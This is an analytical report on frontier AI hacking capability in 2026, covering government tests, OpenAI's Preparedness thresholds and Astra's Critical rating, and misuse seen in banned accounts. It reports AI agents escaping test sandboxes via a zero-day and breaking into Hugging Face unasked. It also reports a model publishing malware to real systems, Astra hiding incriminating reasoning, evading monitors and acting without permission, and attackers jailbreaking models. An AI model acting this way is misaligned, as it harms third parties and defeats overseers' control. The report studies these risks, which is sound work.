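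The most awkward of these conditions is the setup error, a mistake in a router's settings that let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumped compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but little evidence of whether they could get in. The error probably does not explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since Sol would have had the same advantage if it ran on the same network. AISI plans to improve isolation in the next version and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

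The Windows protections were off because they worked badly on the simulated machines. A company that uses them would have removed some of the models' opportunities, and nobody knows whether the models would have found others.

The absence of cloud services is harder to interpret. Most organisations now use cloud companies to manage accounts, store data and detect attacks, so AISI considers a network without these services unusual. Cloud services may protect a company better than it could protect itself, but they also create more places where a mistake can let an attacker in.

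### A lower bound on what?

AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. The earlier work on budgets supports this, and the two models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so they had not reached their limit there. AISI also thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety policy.

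Although these results are a lower bound on the models' ability, the models could succeed less often against real organisations, where a security team might notice the attack in the first hour and end it by disconnecting a machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time. But many organisations have no security team, or have one that does not work at night.

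A separate test suggests that the newest models have improved least at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% at evading detection. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This result is hard to compare directly with AISI's on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, because the two testers used different targets and AISI had switched off some protections.

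The NCSC took account of these limits in its advice to organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. In comments reported by Infosecurity Magazine, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is the strongest reason not to dismiss the result as artificial, since an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies can pick a poorly defended one.

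Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. He also expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra existed by September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. His forecast allows for a longer lag, which is sensible because AISI measured the lag on models from before the April jump. If he is right, the safeguards that AISI switched off for the test will protect organisations from this level of ability for about a year at most.

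## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyber capability

OpenAI uses its own rules to decide whether to release a model. These rules set two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI rated all its models below High for hacking until February 2026. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical.

### How test results become a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could help many ordinary criminals without making harm on that scale more likely, so a rating below High does not mean that the model gives attackers little help.

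The table paraphrases the two thresholds for hacking. A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Protect the model from theft; have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use |
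| Critical | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits without human help; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development as well as before release, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve |

Before releasing an advanced model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. For each test, OpenAI has already chosen a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers could get from the model.

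The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as work by outside experts. It uses the scores but isn't bound by them, because it also considers how reliable the tests are. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report, on safeguards, and judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's senior leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

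OpenAI tracks a danger only if people could not cause it with existing tools alone, without advanced AI. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example of this baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model.

### From below High to High

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI still rated the newer model below High, but expected a model to cross that threshold soon. On 10 December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

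The case for preparing early is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI later said its first safeguards for High cyber capability took months of work. If a company starts that work only when a model crosses the threshold, it has to either delay the model or release it without the safeguards.

OpenAI described High differently in the December post than in the framework. The post gave two examples of High capability. One was being able to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is easier than automating them. The other was developing zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds closer to Critical. Readers could not tell from the two descriptions exactly where the High threshold was.

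Eight days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The company had studied past cyber-attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required the attackers to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently. It tested these skills with professional-level CTFs, its own cyber ranges, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI reasoned that a High model would do very well on all three, but that doing so would not prove a model was High, because the tests are easier than attacks on hardened targets. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not perform consistently enough to be rated High.

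GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, passed all the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious, writing that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

The published scores only partly explain the change in rating. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the CTFs. On the cyber ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which is a poor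 measure of consistency. OpenAI also pointed to what GPT-5.3-Codex did in particular runs, such as keeping control of a machine over an unreliable connection.

However, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tasks when Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a set of long operations in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. OpenAI was therefore right to call its rating of the model a precaution.

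### Tests in which agents attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it rated High, and on a more capable research prototype. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, and the models ran as agents in an environment with no direct internet access.

OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents exploited a zero-day in the software that supplied them with code packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for the solutions to their test. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's models were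 responsible.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. It wrote in its technical report that agents had begun leaving one another messages through the same package software in May, and that some had reached the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents running ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the software on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the earlier break-in.

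OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found that the attack's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were not.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to escape their test environments, which Irregular provided, because someone had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so at first they took real systems for part of the exercise.

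The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, reasoned that it was wrong, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warned against inferring a trend from so few cases. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

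AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI had already recognised in its framework that a model might cause harm without a malicious user. But the developers put their main protections on the products they sold, and testers have to switch those protections off to find out what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe their public models' safeguards would have prevented the incidents in their tests. The risk may therefore be greatest during testing, when a new model has the fewest restrictions and its developer does not yet know how capable it is.

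The Anthropic cases also show that an agent far below the Critical threshold can do harm. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The Critical threshold is defined by attacks on hardened targets, so it is not designed to cover this danger.

Both companies changed how they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should confirm that the test environment is sealed, check that each task has a solution, and state which targets are off limits. They should also monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Checking for solutions matters because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI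 paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI first warned that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it had finished testing the model. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, and planned tests by governments and safety organisations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

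Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this may overstate its ability because it could have learned about the benchmark's published flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra also succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

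The strongest evidence came from tests in which Astra attacked real, widely used software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's security experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

In the first test, Astra had to find new flaws in a browser and use them to take control of the computer running it. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the second test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

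Other tests also show a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Sandbox Bench and SRE-Bench, and Irregular ran the other two.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
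| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long operations (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's results on FrontierCyber are the best reason to doubt the rating. Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular had labelled Elite. Astra made one of its successful attacks, on a browser's JavaScript engine, with the browser's sandbox switched off by Irregular.

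Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra could not do this kind of work. If it could solve a quarter of such challenges, it would still fail all seven about 13% of the time. Irregular's labels reflect predicted difficulty and are an imperfect guide to what models find hard, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but 30% of the Medium ones.

Whether Astra meets the first definition of Critical depends on what "many" means. OpenAI's experts reported full attacks on one browser and one operating system. Astra also found zero-days in databases and phones during Irregular's tests, but those targets were not fully hardened. The evidence shows Astra could do what the definition describes to some hardened systems, but OpenAI has not said how many would be enough. AISI's Zero Energy result, published three months later, gives independent support for a Critical rating under the second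 definition, which concerns whole attacks from a general goal.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The company had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested these with cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 36% of the time against Astra (1 − 0.915⁵) and 93% of the time against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts can still get past refusals, which is why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

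The second layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse. Some monitor the model's internal activity and, if an answer may be about to become harmful, pause it while another system checks it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of risky use. Four outside companies tried to get past the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

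OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for customers it has checked, through a programme called Daybreak. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders. The identity checks are therefore an important safeguard, since a criminal who passed them or took over a defender's account would get much more help. OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security and continues to monitor them. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI also offers $1 billion in subsidised access to groups such as local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software.

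Another system checks for harmful actions that no user requested. It monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. But it runs while Astra works, so it may react too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

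OpenAI's evidence that Astra would behave better than Sol is mixed. The company built a simulated version of the Hugging Face situation, with tempting targets around a very hard task. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on software maintainers, and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without receiving it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

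### What "cannot rule out" means

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its tests had shown its models were too weak to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In February 2026 it reversed the burden of proof and began requiring High safeguards for any model it could not show was below High.

The change makes sense if a missed danger would cost far more than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose safeguards cost *C* in money, delay and inconvenience to honest users, and would prevent a loss of *L* if the model is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when:

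*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 20 times *C*, this is true whenever *p* is above 5%. A developer that waits until it thinks a model is more likely than not to be dangerous would wait much too long.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not indicate how large *p* is. A developer with poor tests could truthfully use it about almost any model. The phrase also puts very different models in the same category. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although it solved no CyScenarioBench challenges, and gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved six of the ten at least once and took part in the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who relies on the ratings should therefore also look at the test results.

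### OpenAI as judge of its own models

OpenAI chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and profits from the release. It can also change the rules. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version drops that score and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two standards might lead to the same decisions, but outsiders have less to check under the new one.

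OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. When it confirmed Astra's rating, it quoted the 2025 definitions and described the safeguards it had chosen for this model, but didn't mention an update or a general standard for Critical safeguards. This makes it hard for outsiders to enforce the rule that OpenAI should halt development until it has specified such a standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

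Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition would be easy to meet if the competitor released an open-weight model, since users can remove that model's safeguards. If open-weight models match Astra in 2027, as Haigh expects, OpenAI may have to decide whether to use the clause.

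*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, welcomed the framework but called its Critical thresholds too high and warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. The Hugging Face incident supports the first concern. OpenAI says Astra is the first model it has designated Critical, so the research prototype that had already broken out of its test and into Hugging Face's systems never received that rating. Those systems may not have counted as hardened, and OpenAI took the prototype out of use after the incident. Still, if a model can break into another company without clearly crossing the Critical threshold, the threshold gives a late warning.

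OpenAI's record since then supports the concern about gaming less strongly. It announced the possible Critical rating the day after reaching that conclusion, published Irregular's unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones, and accepted delays and restrictions on a product it wanted to sell. However, a public failure had given it reasons to do this, and a Critical rating may attract customers who want the strongest security tools. Outside tests such as AISI's can check the claim about capability, but outsiders can less easily check that the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI keeps parts of its safeguards report secret to avoid helping attackers.

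## What banned accounts show about real misuse

The accounts that developers ban for breaking their rules show how attackers use models, which tests of a model's abilities don't measure. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model, Claude, had done most of the work of breaking in. Anthropic later studied 832 banned accounts and found that attackers mostly used Claude to prepare attacks and seldom used it to move around inside a victim's network.

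### What a developer can see

A developer can read users' requests, the files they supply and the answers they receive. If the model works as an agent, the developer can also see the commands it runs and many of the results. The developer may therefore notice an attack while the attacker is still choosing targets and writing tools, long before a victim could.

Misuse is much harder to see once it leaves the developer's platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live, and then depends on outside research to learn what the operation achieved. Hacking presents the same problem when a user copies code out of a chat and runs it elsewhere.

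Attackers may also use several companies' models. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used one program to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Each company could see only its own part of that work. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer has no record of its use.

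Attackers sometimes use other people's accounts. Software connects to an AI service with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic reports that, in spring 2026, one hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, hiding the activity among the real owners' requests. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers.

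### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. It called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

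The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. After a person chose a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested an exploit. It went no further until a person had reviewed its findings and approved the attack.

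Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems they opened. Human operators decided whether to use them to go further into the network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours, and the operator needed 5 to 20 minutes.

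Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. It based this on the volume and pattern of requests, which at times came several per second, much faster than a person could make them. The estimate covers the attacks but not the work of building the software that ran them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built this software and that it was the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that Claude could save a skilled group a lot of labour, but weak evidence that a beginner could have run such a campaign in 2025.

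Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators may have required human approval at certain points to catch Claude's errors as much as out of caution.

This obstacle is smaller when software can check a result automatically, as it can with a stolen password. Anthropic reported that by 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal group had added a step to re-test its agents' findings before relying on them.

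### The objections

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that defenders could not act on anything in the report and that existing security products could detect the techniques. The Stack collected similar criticisms and contrasted Anthropic's account with one from the security company Volexity, which gave technical details of a different group that it believed was using language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

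Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but everyone else had to take Anthropic's word for what happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several later operations, which partly answers the criticism for those cases but not for GTG-1002.

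Beaumont was right that the methods were ordinary. Anthropic itself had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the group's own software mainly connected them. This is a good objection to any claim that Claude made a new kind of attack possible, but not to the claim that Claude saved labour, because ordinary tools still need someone to run them and interpret the results.

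Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cyber security agency, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks Claude had really accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. Hackers were automating scans and password checks long before language models existed, so some of the 80–90% might have needed little human work anyway. Klein's estimate of ten people is the closest thing to a measure of uplift, but it is an expert's judgement without a comparison group.

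Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built its own system instead of using Claude, which is run by an American company with a strong security team. She suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice them. Klein defended the attribution by citing the targets, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and working hours of about nine to six with weekends off. Saade's explanation is speculative, but if other groups have built their own systems, as she would have expected, the most careful attackers are missing from developers' records.

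In October 2025, OpenAI denied that its models had given attackers novel capabilities. Anthropic had already found GTG-1002 by then but had not yet told the public. Both companies could have been right about their own services, but a reader who had only OpenAI's report would have missed the most autonomous misuse known at the time.

### What 832 accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view than a single campaign can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail to identify the user's methods, so the study probably underrepresents people whom Anthropic stopped after a few requests.

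The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques by the aims they serve, such as avoiding detection, and calls these aims tactics. The accounts' activity covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
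| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

These figures describe what people used Claude for, not whether they succeeded. Someone who asked for help with malware may never have used the malware.

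Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network, perhaps because attackers didn't want help with this step, or because the models were too poor at it, as Anthropic's tests suggested in early 2025. Attackers may also have switched to another service for this step. Or Anthropic may have banned many accounts before their users got that far, in which case successful monitoring would make attackers look less ambitious than they were.

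The typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Activity shifted slightly towards live operations. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The meaning of this increase depends on how Anthropic calculates risk.

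### The risk score

Anthropic gives each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, and intelligence about who they are |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could enable the harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences |

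Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a worrying account would still stand out if one was missing. Suppose someone has clearly malicious intent and has built working malware, but there is no sign of a victim. With 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, the account scores 60, whereas multiplication would give zero. Addition makes sense for a company that wants to intervene early, but the resulting score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge.

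The score also doesn't measure uplift, because it has no baseline and gives more points to skilled users, who often have less to gain from a model. An expert who hardly needed Claude could score higher than a beginner who could have done little without it.

Automated systems also produce parts of the score. Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and tools, and Anthropic's safety classifiers contribute to the impact score. When the researchers removed Claude's grades and ranked the accounts again, the top six stayed in the same order, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean they were identical. Claude's grades therefore have little influence on the ranking, but this check does not show that the rest of the score is accurate. Anthropic could test this by asking independent experts to grade a sample of accounts, or by comparing the scores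 with what happened to the victims.

Better detection could account for some of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues accept. A simple calculation shows how much better it would have to be to explain the whole rise. Suppose that 335 of every 1,000 malicious users were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and that Anthropic at first caught all kinds of user equally often. If it then became 2.5 times as likely to catch the higher-risk users, and no better at catching the rest, their share of the banned accounts would become:

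(335 × 2.5) / (335 × 2.5 + 665) ≈ 56%

That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic expanded its detection of cyber-attacks after it found GTG-1002, near the start of the study's second half. The expanded detection probably explains part of the rise, but the published figures do not show how much.

When many accounts are close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a small change in behaviour can also move many of them across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of 6 points would produce the entire rise. An increase that small would fit the finding that users' techniques hardly changed. The rise is therefore reasonable evidence that misuse became more serious, but it does not mean that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous.

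Guru and colleagues also found that accounts that used Claude to move through networks scored higher on average (56.4) than accounts overall (46.8). This may be partly circular, because signs of capability and possible harm raise the score, and moving through networks is a sign of both.

GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. It stood out because its software let Claude link the techniques together and choose what to do next. MITRE's catalogue had no category for this, so the study's percentages don't measure how many attackers let Claude run an operation. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but people can use it to write a single script as well as to direct a long attack.

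### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used the study to adjust its classifiers towards the techniques most common among high-scoring accounts. It also began developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own, and started talks with MITRE about adding such behaviour to the catalogue. It now immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

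Many other requests could come from either defenders or criminals. Anthropic directs the higher-risk ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using its models. Like OpenAI's Daybreak, the programme depends on the provider knowing who the user is as well as what they want.

Anthropic reports that attackers have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside testers and trusted access programmes. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group failed, but it stole several companies' API keys from an AI supplier.

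Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. The attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Its safeguards and restrictions on access may have worked, although some misuse could have gone unnoticed. Either way, the known cases show what attackers did with models weaker than the best ones in Anthropic's tests.

### Google's changing verdict

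Google can see more than the accounts on its own AI service. Its Threat Intelligence Group also tracks hacking groups and draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for victims. Mandiant may find signs of AI in an attack even if the attacker used another company's model.

In January 2025 Google reported that hackers who used Gemini were becoming more productive but had not developed novel capabilities. That assessment had changed by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described new malware that used AI to alter its behaviour while it ran. Google said that attackers had deployed such malware in active operations. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, again emphasised productivity gains, in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

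In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, but the attackers still needed a valid password. They had planned to attack many systems, but Google helped the tool's developers respond and may have prevented the attack.

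Google inferred that the criminals had used AI from the exploit's code, which had long explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It had no chat records to confirm this, and it did not think they had used Gemini. A person could write code like this, but would have little reason to put a made-up severity score in a secret attack tool. The code is therefore good evidence that AI helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since the criminals could have found the flaw themselves and then asked a model for the exploit.

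Anthropic found something similar on a larger scale. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of the group's automated systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed, in its own lab, several new flaws in a security product. Anthropic wrote that no operation in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, but attackers can exploit a new flaw with a familiar technique. So even when attackers use no new techniques, a model may have helped them a great deal in finding new flaws.

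Mandiant's work also produced the kind of evidence that critics had found lacking in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, because Mandiant's investigation began with a victim. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The attacker gave an AI coding tool a prompt and a set of instructions, and in less than six hours the tool had planned, built and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials. According to Help Net Security, the agents looked for vulnerable systems and fixed problems without human help.

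Google included this case in its September report but said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In the same week, Anthropic described agents that had attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about what counts as autonomous. Anthropic said people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, so its cases might not have met Google's standard.

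Google published its next update ten weeks later, on 16 November, and said in the title that AI-run attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Its researchers had found a system that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement, and they linked it to attacks on French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. They also found attackers using or testing freely available frameworks that connect several agents. Google's September statement that it had "not yet" seen full autonomy was therefore soon out of date.

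### Where the companies agree

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in November that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale. Anthropic had similarly written in September that the attacks were familiar but that AI had changed their cost. Their agreement is more credible because both companies sell AI models and would attract more attention by announcing an entirely new kind of attack.

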